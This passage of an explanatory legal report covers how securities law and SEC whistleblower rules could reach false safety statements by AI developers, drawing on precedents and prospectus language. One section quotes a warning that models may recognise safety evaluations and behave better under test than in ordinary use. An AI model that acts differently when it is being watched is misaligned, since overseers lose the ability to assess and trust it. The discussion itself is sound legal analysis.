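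Massey's lawyers called the general statements, such as its claim to be an industry leader in safety, "immaterial puffery". The court disagreed, because investors could check the leadership claim against accident and violation records, and because Massey had tied safety to money. It had told investors that "a safe mine is a profitable mine" and put safety first in a formula for shareholder value. The ruling qualifies the low rank of "We take safety seriously" among Larkfield's six sentences. That sentence would support a legal claim more strongly if Larkfield had also told the funds that customers chose it because of its safety record.

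The court was also willing to treat a risk warning as misleading. Massey had told investors that violations occur "from time to time", but inspectors had issued more than 500 citations at Upper Big Branch alone in the year before the explosion.

Massey's best defence was that the market already knew about its citations, because the government published every one in an online database. The US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia declined to settle that point so early in the case, because it depended on whether a reasonable investor could have found and used the data. To succeed with this defence, a company must show that the truth reached the public with enough force to offset its own misleading statements. AI developers would probably try it too. If a long technical report disclosed on page 140 that the company had cut a test short, a court would have to ask whether investors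 who read the one-line summary had learned that.

Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey in 2011, settled with the shareholders for $265 million. The court approved the settlement on 4 June 2014, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents investors. The investors had claimed losses of more than $1.2 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alpha Natural Resources Settlement Wins Court Approval*, so they recovered at most about 22% of that amount.

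### SolarWinds' security statement

The SolarWinds case is the most useful precedent for claims on a company's website. In 2020 attackers widely thought to work for Russian foreign intelligence hid malicious code in an update to the company's Orion software, potentially gaining access to thousands of its customers. SolarWinds's website had a "Security Statement" that described its password rules, limits on system access, and methods for writing secure software. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer, for overstating these practices to investors.

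*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He held that the security claims in the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts were puffery. He also rejected the SEC's claim that the company's first public notice of the attack was incomplete, because the notice was written while the investigation was still under way and the SEC was judging it in hindsight.

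The SEC also argued that the internal accounting controls required of companies with listed shares include protection against hackers. If a court had accepted this, the SEC could have treated poor security as a violation regardless of what the company had said, which would have helped AI insiders. Engelmayer ruled that accounting controls exist to keep financial transactions accurate and have nothing to do with faults in source code, so an insider at an AI developer still needs to find a misleading statement.

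The judge did let the SEC proceed with its claims about the passwords and access controls described in the Security Statement. The page was public, so it was part of the total mix of information available to investors, and the SEC had alleged specific ways the company's practice differed from it. By that reasoning, a statement written for customers can support a securities claim. A published safety framework that specifies who may access a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, is much more like the Security Statement than a podcast.

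In April 2025 the SEC acknowledged, in a statement of facts agreed with the defendants, that SolarWinds had given employees access according to their roles, enforced password complexity and tested its software for weaknesses. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July but never completed it, and on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

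The SEC's case against SolarWinds would have been hard to win anyway. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that Brown did not draft the Security Statement, and that SolarWinds published it for customers nearly a year before the company went public. Anthropic could make the same point about anything it posted before November 2026. Investors would reply, as they could have against SolarWinds, that the company left the page online after its shares became available to the public.

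Tannenbaum and Rudawski note that many of the facts turned out better for SolarWinds than the SEC had first alleged. Insiders can also overstate a company's failures, because they remember failures better than the times a procedure worked. The Larkfield engineer has logs for all five models, so she can give the SEC a failure rate. A colleague who remembered two alarming conversations about skipped tests would have a much weaker case, even if he was right.

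### Frances Haugen's complaints about Facebook

Boeing, Vale and SolarWinds drew the SEC's attention after public disasters. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, tried to get the agency's attention by giving it internal company records and, as Just Security recounts, filing eight complaints. Each accused Facebook of material misstatements and omissions about some part of its operations. The first, only five pages long, dealt with harm to children.

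Haugen's main concern was the harm Facebook did to its users, including children, and to society, which is largely outside the SEC's remit. Her complaints used the company's internal records to argue that Facebook had misled investors about this harm by giving a public account it knew was too favourable. An employee of an AI company who is worried about what a model might do would likewise have to base an SEC complaint on what the company told investors about it.

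In February 2022 Haugen filed two more complaints, alleging that Facebook had misled investors about its efforts against false information on climate and COVID-19 (The Hill, *Facebook whistleblower alleges company misled investors on climate, COVID-19 misinformation*).

No public SEC case against Facebook is known to have come from any of Haugen's ten complaints. The agency declined in 2021 to say whether it had opened an investigation. It normally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have investigated and decided not to act. Several legal experts doubted at the time that a case would be easy to win, because the accusations were less clear-cut than the accounting frauds the SEC usually pursues. The complaints received enormous publicity and Haugen testified before Congress, but they remain untested as a legal model. A complaint about a claim as definite as Vale's, that every dam had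 a certificate, gives the SEC a much stronger basis for a case.

### What the SEC has charged in AI cases

The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI, a practice often called AI-washing. Gesmer Updegrove describes two from 2024, and Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) covers the three most recent. The table also includes the case against the founder of the shopping app Nate.

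| Case | Claim | Truth, according to the SEC | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia and Global Predictions, March 2024 | These investment advisers used AI in particular ways | Some claims did not match what they could do or did | Settled for a combined $400,000 |
| Founder of Nate, 2025 | The app used AI to complete purchases | People did the work by hand | SEC and criminal fraud charges |
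| GenesisAI, August 2026 | The company had a promising marketplace for AI models and a customer waiting list | The marketplace was never commercially viable and the list did not exist | Settled; the former chief executive pays a $50,000 penalty, plus $50,000 in disgorgement and interest |
| Cryptoaiml, September 2026 | AI trading signals were 98% accurate | There was no real trading platform and no trading | Pending in November 2026 |
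| TSAI Pro, September 2026 | Investors could earn guaranteed profits by renting AI trading bots | The bots did not exist | Pending in November 2026 |

These cases concern whether the AI existed, what it could do, or how the business was doing, not safety practices. Such claims are easier to disprove than a claim about testing. The SEC can show that a trading bot did not exist without deciding what counts as a dangerous-capability test, or whether investors would have cared about one. Legal 500 describes the Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro complaints as alleging confidence scams, in which the operators befriended people online and then stole their money. An established AI developer with a working product and a partly true safety statement would be a very different defendant.

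The number of cases is also small. By Legal 500's count, the SEC brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026. Private investors have been more active, filing more AI-related class actions each year. These suits mostly concern risk disclosures, revenue and customer demand, disappointing results, and claims about what the technology can do. Risk disclosures could include safety problems, but Legal 500 does not list safety testing as a separate subject.

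Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, has given no sign that this is about to change. In his October interview with Reuters, according to Gesmer Updegrove, he said that the agency did not intend to interfere with innovation but wanted companies to describe material information accurately so that investors understand the risks they are taking. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the enforcement chief named at least two kinds of AI fraud that his lawyers look for: using AI to deceive people on social media, and failing to disclose properly how a company uses AI. A false account of safety testing might fit the second kind, especially at a company whose own staff work with untested models, but he seems to have had more ordinary failures in mind.

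### Have any cases reached AI developers' safety statements?

No SEC action or shareholder suit over an AI developer's description of its safety practices appears to have succeeded so far.

The best-known inquiry into a leading developer concerned OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was investigating whether the company had misled its investors. No public charges are known to have followed. OpenAI's board had briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but that complaint does not necessarily involve safety testing. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack deals much more directly with what OpenAI said about its safeguards, but it is not a securities case.

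One reason for the lack of cases may be that investors in an unlisted developer cannot use the presumption of reliance that makes large class actions practical, and Anthropic and SpaceX, xAI's parent, listed only in 2026. If either company's shares fell sharply after a safety failure, investors' lawyers would probably compare its old safety statements with what had since become public, as they did with Massey's.

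A case like Larkfield's would still be new. The SEC has acted on false safety claims after people died or attackers broke in, and on false AI claims when the product or the business was largely fictitious. At Larkfield the product works and nobody has been hurt. The SEC could sue anyway, but it chooses which cases to bring. Tannenbaum and Rudawski see the agency concentrating again on egregious misstatements that harm investors, and they expect its priorities to shift again under a later administration.

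### Does this make every corporate failing a fraud?

Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine popularised the phrase "everything is securities fraud". A company does something bad, its share price falls when the public finds out, and shareholders sue because the company did not tell them. Almost any failing can become a securities case this way, since almost every company has said something favourable about its own conduct.

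Critics have two good reasons to dislike this use of securities law. First, it compensates the wrong people. The SEC directed Boeing's penalty into a fund for investors, although the people who suffered most were the 346 passengers and crew who died, and their families. Second, judges and SEC lawyers would end up deciding how much testing an AI model needs, though Congress gave them neither the mandate nor the expertise to do so.

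The objection is strongest when the accident is the only evidence of a lie, because a developer can test a model carefully, describe the tests honestly, and still miss something. But Larkfield's slide was false before anything went wrong, and a court could establish this from the access logs without deciding how much testing is enough. Engelmayer's ruling also suggests that judges can tell a false statement from an honest mistake, since he dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and kept the part about specific practices.

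A more practical worry is that AI developers would respond by promising less. Most of their safety commitments are voluntary, and their lawyers have reason to prefer "We take safety seriously" to "Every model is tested before internal use." If developers replaced precise claims with vague ones, outsiders would know less about how they test their models, and employees would have fewer promises to hold them to.

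The same fear applies to what people write down inside a company. Tannenbaum and Rudawski report that companies and security chiefs worried that the SolarWinds case would discourage security teams from looking for weaknesses. The email from Larkfield's head of testing is what a good safety manager should send, but it is also the best evidence against the company, so a lawyer who cared only about liability might advise him to telephone instead of writing.

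Defenders of these cases can answer part of this. Securities law punishes a company only for misleading investors about a commitment, not for making or dropping one. California's law also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, so they can't stop making commitments altogether. And investors can draw their own conclusions when a developer stops promising to test before every release and talks about its values instead. If a company would withdraw a promise as soon as someone could check it, investors were probably not learning much from it.

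But company lawyers can be more cautious than that reply implies. A developer that intends to keep its promise may still avoid precise wording, because someone will eventually make a mistake and defending a lawsuit is expensive even if the developer wins. Losing precise promises would be a real loss, although it is hard to say how large.

Developers would do better to report exceptions than to be vague. Larkfield could have written, "Three of our last five models passed our dangerous-capability tests before internal use." That would have been accurate and carried little risk of a fraud claim. The funds might have asked awkward questions or offered a lower price. If Larkfield avoided the sentence for that reason, it would struggle to argue that the skipped tests were immaterial.

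## Identifying which investors were misled

The engineer at Larkfield can show that the slide was false and that management had been warned. The SEC would also ask who saw the slide and what they bought or sold afterwards. Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a) let the agency act against a lie in almost any securities sale, but investors' own rights vary widely. A fund that buys privately has to prove much more than someone who buys the same company's shares in a public offering, and employees who hold shares have a mix of rights that few of them know about.

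### What Regulation D exempts

Most large private placements in the United States rely on Regulation D, a set of SEC rules that lets a company sell securities without registering them if it meets certain conditions. Under the most widely used rule, Rule 506(b), a company may raise any amount if it does not advertise the sale and sells to no more than 35 people who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors include most institutions with over $5 million in assets. Individuals qualify if they earn more than $200,000 a year or have a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. A company that sells only to accredited investors does not have to give them any particular document.

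Regulation D exempts the sale from registration only, and its opening rule says that the antifraud laws still apply.

Without a prospectus, an insider has to look for safety statements in several places.

| Document | What it is | A safety statement it might contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch deck | The slides a company shows to possible investors | "No model enters internal use before passing our dangerous-capability tests" |
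| Data room | An online folder of company records that investors' advisers can search | Test reports, or written answers to a fund's questions about security |
| Side letter | A separate agreement with one investor | A promise to tell that investor about every serious safety incident |
| Purchase agreement | The contract for the shares | A representation that the company follows its published safety policy |

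Engineers rarely see the purchase agreement, but they may have helped write an answer for the data room, and a draft of that answer shows what the company knew. If the company filed a Form D, anyone can look up the date of the first sale and the amount sold so far, which helps establish whether a false statement was made before investors bought.

The data room can also help the company. If Larkfield had put its access logs there, it would argue that the funds already had the truth. A court would then have to decide whether a fund that receives thousands of files has learned what one of them shows. The Massey court had to consider a similar question about the government's online database of mine citations.

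### Sophisticated investors and non-reliance clauses

Courts expect a fund with its own analysts and lawyers to ask questions. If Larkfield had offered the logs and a fund had not read them, the fund might fail to show that it reasonably relied on the slide.

The purchase agreement may create a second obstacle. Many such agreements contain a non-reliance clause, in which the buyer confirms that it has relied only on the statements in the agreement. The clause is aimed at claims based on statements made elsewhere, such as the slide. Federal appeals courts differ on its effect. In *Harsco Corp. v. Segui* (1996), the court for New York enforced such a clause between sophisticated parties. In *AES Corp. v. Dow Chemical Co.* (2003), the court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that the clause does not automatically defeat a federal fraud claim, because the Securities Exchange Act voids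 any agreement to waive its protections. That court still treated the clause as evidence that the buyer's reliance was unreasonable.

If a fund's lawyers had copied the slide's sentence into the purchase agreement, the non-reliance clause would not cover it, and the fund could probably sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone at Larkfield knew the sentence was untrue.

The SEC can ignore most of this because it does not have to prove reliance and a private contract cannot limit its powers. Larkfield could still argue that internal testing was not material because experienced funds did not care about it, but the clause would add little to that argument.

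Private buyers also cannot use Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which would otherwise be their easiest route. The section lets buyers return their shares and recover the price if the seller used a misleading prospectus or spoken statement, unless the seller proves that it took reasonable care. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd Co.* (1995), the buyers of a packaging company sued under this section to cancel the sale after finding that the company's earnings were lower than the sellers had estimated. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a "prospectus" is a document used in a public offering, so a contract for a private sale isn't one.

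State law fills some of the gap. California, where most of the leading AI labs are based, lets buyers in a private sale sue the seller over a material misstatement without proving they relied on it.

### Theranos as the private-company precedent

The SEC's best-known fraud case against a private company concerned Theranos, a blood-testing start-up. In March 2018 the agency accused the company, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Ramesh Balwani of raising more than $700 million from investors by deceiving them about its technology, business and finances. Theranos had told investors that its portable analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. According to the SEC, the device could complete only a few tests, and Theranos ran most patients' samples on machines made by other companies. Theranos had also falsely claimed that the US military was using its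 technology in Afghanistan.

Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Holmes paid a $500,000 penalty, gave up control of the company and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

Theranos's investors included wealthy families and professional funds, some of which had done little checking. Their carelessness might have hurt them in a private lawsuit, but it did not stop the SEC from bringing charges. The case is also a useful comparison because it concerned claims about a technology's performance that outsiders could not easily test. Larkfield is a less extreme defendant because its models work.

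The Theranos criminal trials illustrate the limits of relying on investor-fraud law to protect the public. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, who had received unreliable medical results. A separate jury later convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

### Employees as investors

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and options, so employees may be among the investors whom a false safety statement misleads. Whether a grant counts as a sale depends on what the employee gives in return. Courts have generally found a sale when someone negotiates for options as part of their pay. Suppose an engineer turns down a higher salary elsewhere because Larkfield offers her options and tells her that it tests every model first. She has given up money for a security, and the statement may have influenced her. The SEC's staff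 has taken the view that a company makes no sale when it gives shares to its whole workforce and asks for nothing in return. An employee who later pays to turn options into shares is clearly buying them.

Private companies usually issue this pay under Rule 701, which exempts it from registration but not from the antifraud rules. If a company sells more than $10 million of securities under the rule in twelve months, it must give the employees financial statements and a description of the risks. In 2018 the SEC fined Credit Karma, then a private finance company, $160,000 for granting about $14 million in options without providing this information. A large AI lab would easily pass the threshold. Its staff may therefore already have a description of the company's risks, written for investors, that they can compare with what they see at work.

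In a tender offer, the company or an outside fund offers to buy shares from many holders at a fixed price. In October 2025, for example, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors. An exaggerated safety claim in such a sale would mislead the buyers, while the employees who sold would benefit from the higher price. Employees who sell lose when the company makes its prospects look worse than they are. The SEC brought such a case in 2011 against Stiefel Laboratories, a private maker of skin treatments, alleging that the company had bought back shares, largely from employees, at prices it knew were far too low.

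Many employees neither buy nor sell shares. An engineer who kept her shares because she believed the company's safety claims cannot sue under Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court ruled in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that only actual buyers and sellers may. The SEC could still act if others had traded.

An employee who knows about the deception might commit fraud herself by selling her shares. If the Larkfield engineer sold hers to a fund that still believed the slide, she would be trading on important information that the buyer lacked. Reporting the slide to the SEC would not make such a sale lawful.

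### Section 11 and public offerings

When a company goes public, investors gain a much stronger remedy. Buyers of the registered shares can sue under Section 11, as Omnicare's investors did, over a misleading registration statement, which includes the prospectus. They do not have to prove scienter or carelessness, or usually even reliance. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described the issuer's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". The issuer can defend itself by proving that the buyer knew the truth, or reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for another reason.

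If the slide's sentence had appeared in a registration statement, Larkfield could not defend itself by saying that the chief executive never opened the May email. That claim would help the chief executive only if he could show that he had made a reasonable investigation and had grounds to believe the sentence.

Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also escape liability by proving that they investigated properly, so a safety engineer who points out a false sentence internally before the offering gives them a personal reason to look into it. Only investors can sue under Section 11, but the SEC can bring charges under Section 17(a) and can block or suspend a misleading registration statement.

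Section 11 also caps damages at the public offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher, at about $111. If a court found a material misstatement in the prospectus, an investor who bought at $111 and sold at $70 would have lost $41 a share but could recover at most $13, the difference between the offering price and the sale price. If the price never fell below $83, nobody could recover anything under Section 11. Investors must also sue within a year of when they found or should have found the misstatement, and no later than three years after the offering.

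### Tracing shares to the offering

An investor who sues under Section 11 must show that his shares came from the registered offering. In 2019 the messaging company Slack listed on the New York Stock Exchange without selling new shares. On the first day, holders could sell 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 30,000 shares that day and more later, and sued after the price fell. He could not tell whether his shares were registered, since shares of the same class are interchangeable once they trade. In *Slack Technologies, LLC v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 11 covers only shares registered under the misleading registration statement.

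A high probability that an investor's shares came from a registered offering may not be enough to show that they did. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected statistical proof even though more than 90% of the available shares came from the registered offering.

In a traditional public offering, tracing is usually easy at first, because existing shareholders normally agree not to sell for several months. It becomes harder once they start selling. At $83 a share, Anthropic sold about 980 million registered shares in its $81 billion public offering and about 310 million unregistered ones in its $26 billion private placement. Employees and early investors hold many more. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq in late 2027 will probably be unable to show where they came from. That buyer could still sue under Rule 10b-5 but would have to prove scienter.

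### Forecasts and the safe harbour

Congress's safe harbour for forecasts excludes tender offers, initial public offerings, and companies that don't report to the SEC. In these cases, a company has to rely on an older rule made by judges, under which specific warnings next to a forecast can stop it from being misleading, but generic warnings offer little protection.

The table compares the four kinds of transaction. Rule 10b-5 applies to all of them.

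| Transaction | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Safe harbour for forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private placement by a private lab | No | No | No |
| Tender offer for employees' shares | No | No | No |
| Initial public offering | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trading after a listing | Only if the buyer can trace the shares | Generally no | Usually yes |

### Safety statements in Anthropic's prospectus

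Anthropic's 2026 prospectus contains several kinds of statements, and an insider would need different evidence to challenge each kind. The evidence described here is hypothetical and does not imply that Anthropic misled anyone.

Wording can change between versions of a filing. Anthropic warned on the cover of the October document that its information "is not complete and may be changed". Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration statement took effect, shortly before trading began. Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed an even earlier draft, from September, for the Reuters article *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. An insider who remembered a sentence from that draft would have to check that it was still in the registration statement when it took effect.

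The prospectus cover describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic says the trust is "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". Whether a trustee has a financial interest is a fact, so an undisclosed stake in Anthropic, or in a fund that owned its shares, could make the description misleading. "Intended to operate" is a claim about purpose, so an insider challenging it would need evidence that the founders planned from the start to direct the trustees. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the prospectus explains that power clearly, an investor could not complain that Anthropic had hidden it.

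Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic tells investors it has strict guardrails and trusted access programs designed to block misuse. The claim that these protections exist is a statement of present fact. One successful attack would be weak evidence that it is false, since a system designed to block misuse can still fail. Records showing that staff routinely gave customers restricted access without the required checks would be much stronger evidence. So would proof that the company had switched off a filter for an important group of customers. "Strict" is harder to test, unless an internal document defines it.

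**Models that recognise tests (a warning about the present).** In the September draft, Anthropic said that models' potential awareness of its evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The admission is frank, but the word "potential" could still mislead. If researchers had already found that a new model recognised most of its safety tests and behaved worse when it didn't recognise them, the word would present a known problem as a possible one. Anthropic could reply that investors already knew, because it has published results on this in the reports that accompany its models.

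The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a risk factor in which Anthropic warns that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Anthropic adds that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. The warning could be a half-truth if the company had already withdrawn a released model for this reason without disclosing it. But Hindustan Times reports that the filing also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do. An insider would therefore have to identify an event that closely matched the warning and was missing from the filing.

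**Rewards for safety.** Anthropic wrote in the September draft that it believes building secure and trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". The first belief is a value judgement and the second is a forecast. Low profits from safety work would not make the forecast misleading, because Anthropic also described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, according to Wang and Soni. The best evidence that it was misleading would be a message in which senior managers agreed that customers were leaving because of the company's safety measures and would keep leaving.

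The amount of resources Anthropic devotes to safety is a harder case. In the draft, the company called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" without giving an amount. Earlier in September, it had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Some investors might not call 6% intensive, but the phrase doesn't specify an amount, and Anthropic had made the figure public. An insider would have a better argument if the company had chosen an unusually high week and presented it as typical. The misleading statement would then be the 6% figure, which appeared outside the draft, so Section 11 would not apply unless the registration statement included it.

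Anthropic's published safety policy is easier to compare with the company's records. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, covers when the company issues risk reports, what it may redact, and how it selects outside reviewers. If Anthropic told investors that it followed this policy, an insider could compare each procedure with what happened. She would need the right version, because the company has revised the policy several times since 2023.

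thezvi objects more generally that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and what the company would sacrifice for safety. Even an insider who agreed would not have a securities claim on that basis alone. A company may describe its business in a calm tone, and the insider would have to point to a material fact that made a particular sentence misleading.

### The private placement and the listing-day pledge

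The buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement could read the same prospectus as investors in the public offering, but their legal position is much weaker. They bought unregistered shares, so Section 11 does not cover them, and under *Gustafson* they probably cannot use Section 12(a)(2) either. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia can protect themselves better than most buyers, and a purchase agreement of this size would normally include detailed representations. If a safety statement in the prospectus proved false, the SEC could cite the private sales as well as the public ones.

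Amodei's listing-day pledge to pace training and deployment came too late to influence people who had already agreed to buy at $83. It could have influenced anyone who bought on the Nasdaq afterwards. Rule 10b-5 would apply to those later purchases, but Section 11 would not, because he made the pledge outside the registration statement.

Anthropic might claim the safe harbour, since it was a reporting company by then. Investors would answer that a promise on the first day of trading is a statement in connection with the public offering, which the safe harbour excludes. Either way, they would need evidence that Amodei did not mean the promise, such as a decision from early November to release a model by a fixed date, whatever the tests found. Fast releases would be weak evidence because, according to Wang and Soni, Anthropic had said in the draft that a "continuous and overlapping cadence"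 of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier.

### How SpaceX described xAI

SpaceX gave much less space to risk than Anthropic did. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 38 pages of risk factors in a SpaceX filing of more than 250 pages, compared with Anthropic's 93 out of 335. A longer list is not necessarily more honest, and a company that mostly sells rockets and internet access has less reason to discuss AI. But if Anthropic warned about a danger that SpaceX left out, an Anthropic shareholder would find it harder than a SpaceX shareholder to claim that the danger came as a surprise.

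SpaceX's warnings about xAI also seem to focus on what governments might do to it, whereas many of Anthropic's are about what its models might do. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned of regulatory risks involving privacy and security, and named AI laws in the European Union, California and New York. An insider at xAI would therefore look for different evidence. A warning that regulators might investigate could mislead investors if an investigation had already begun, and a warning that xAI might fail to comply with a law could mislead them if managers knew it was already breaking that law.

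If Kim, the engineer who is suing xAI, did warn the company as he says, his complaints could help show what managers knew when SpaceX later wrote its risk factors. They would not be enough alone, because a prediction that a company will break the law does not show that it has done so. MLex's account covers only the initial filing. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* is a later amendment, and a lawyer would have to work from the version that took effect.

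Materiality may be harder to prove at SpaceX than at a company that only develops AI, such as Larkfield. An accident that destroyed $20 billion of value would wipe out Larkfield. SpaceX was worth more than $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading, so the same loss would be less than 1% of its value. An xAI employee would have to explain why a safety lapse at xAI mattered to people buying shares in the whole group, perhaps by showing that SpaceX had told them much of its future growth would come from AI.

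## Checking what a confidentiality agreement can forbid

The engineer at Larkfield has good evidence that the company misled its investors, but she signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. Suppose she now resigns, and Larkfield offers her six months' pay to sign a second agreement that requires her to keep its secrets and never criticise it. Such agreements are common, and most of their restrictions are lawful, but a company cannot lawfully forbid contact with the SEC.

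### What Rule 21F-17 says

Under Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011, "no person" may do anything to hinder someone from "communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible breach of securities law. One example in the rule is enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*.

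A company or its managers can therefore break the rule without using an agreement. In 2022 the SEC fined David Hansen, a co-founder of the private software company NS8, under this rule. It found that he had helped cut off the computer access of an employee who complained that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers.

The rule exempts agreements that protect information about the legal representation of a client, mainly confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. If the head of testing had sent his May email to Larkfield's lawyer to ask for legal advice, the engineer might not be free to give it to the SEC. She could still tell the SEC what the access logs show, because she knows that from her own work. A second paragraph of the rule lets SEC staff talk directly to an employee who has contacted them, without the consent of the company's lawyers.

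The phrase "no person" does not limit the rule to employers and employees, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* page. Bishop points out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone. According to the law firm Willkie, the SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015 and then more than 20 others, some against private companies that had sold securities in private offerings. Larkfield and OpenAI both fit that description.

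### Why the wording alone can be a violation

The SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. The clearest recent example is the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 people leaving Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, signed separation agreements to receive severance pay. The agreements allowed them to file charges with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but made them waive any resulting award.

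The SEC said it knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the waiver, or in which anyone had refused to talk to SEC staff because of it. The SEC still found a violation, because people had to give up possible awards to get their severance. Foot Locker paid $148,000. It had started removing the clause in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but had missed some of its templates.

Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) describes the rule as purely preventive, since it requires neither harm nor proof that the clause deterred anyone. Requiring such proof would make the rule hardest to enforce against the most effective clauses, because when a clause persuades an employee not to call the SEC, the agency has no way of knowing that she would have called.

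Taking away a whistleblower award can stop a report almost as well as forbidding it, because some employees will risk their careers only if they have a chance of receiving one. A company could still fairly object that penalizing such a term punishes careless drafting, since Foot Locker's agreements told people that they could report and the company was already fixing the rest.

Courts have rarely examined the SEC's reading of the rule, because companies usually settle. Foot Locker settled without admitting the findings. But in 2021 a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had no power to make the rule. The defendant, Collector's Coffee, had allegedly tried to make investors promise not to contact the agency. Another company could make the same argument, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

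### The main orders

The first case concerned KBR, an engineering contractor. KBR made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed their interviews without the legal department's permission. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto represented the whistleblower, according to its *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. The table compares the order in the KBR case with the most important later ones.

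| Date | Company | What the wording did | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2015 | KBR | Made witnesses get permission before discussing their interviews | $130,000 |
| August 2016 | BlueLinx, a building-products distributor | Made departing staff notify the legal department or get its approval before disclosing confidential information, and waive awards | $265,000 |
| September 2023 | Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company | Made departing staff waive awards | $225,000 |
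| January 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities, a broker | Let clients who received certain payments answer the SEC's questions, but not contact it first | $18 million |
| September 2024 | Seven listed companies | In most cases, let staff report but barred them from collecting awards | Over $3 million combined |
| May 2026 | Foot Locker | Made departing staff waive awards | $148,000 |

Monolith is the most useful precedent for staff at private labs. Mondaq's *SEC Fines Private Employer for Language in Employee Separation Agreements* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC fined Monolith even though its agreements, as Carlton Fields' *Juggling Act* notes, said in general terms that departing staff kept the right to file charges with government agencies.

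The offending language in the September 2024 cases was ordinary. National Law Review's *Whistleblower Language in Separation Agreements Results in Large Settlements with SEC* reports that most of the agreements explicitly left staff free to report misconduct. Acadia Healthcare received the largest penalty, $1.386 million, according to Nair's *Acadia, AppFolio, AKA Brands Among 7 Publicly Listed Firms Charged By SEC*.

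Enforcement then slowed. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes the Foot Locker settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's current leadership. Debevoise also notes that the penalty was exactly $1,000 per agreement and suggests this could become a benchmark. Earlier penalties did not follow such a formula. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over releases that at least 362 clients had signed, or about $50,000 per client.

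### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

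Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the next day that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature casts doubt on his claim that he had not known about the provision, though it doesn't prove that he had read or remembered it.

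Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them.

The public debate was mostly about whether former staff could warn the public, which Rule 21F-17 does not cover. A company does not break this rule by threatening a former employee with a large financial loss for talking to a journalist. The legal question was whether OpenAI's agreements also restricted what people could tell the SEC.

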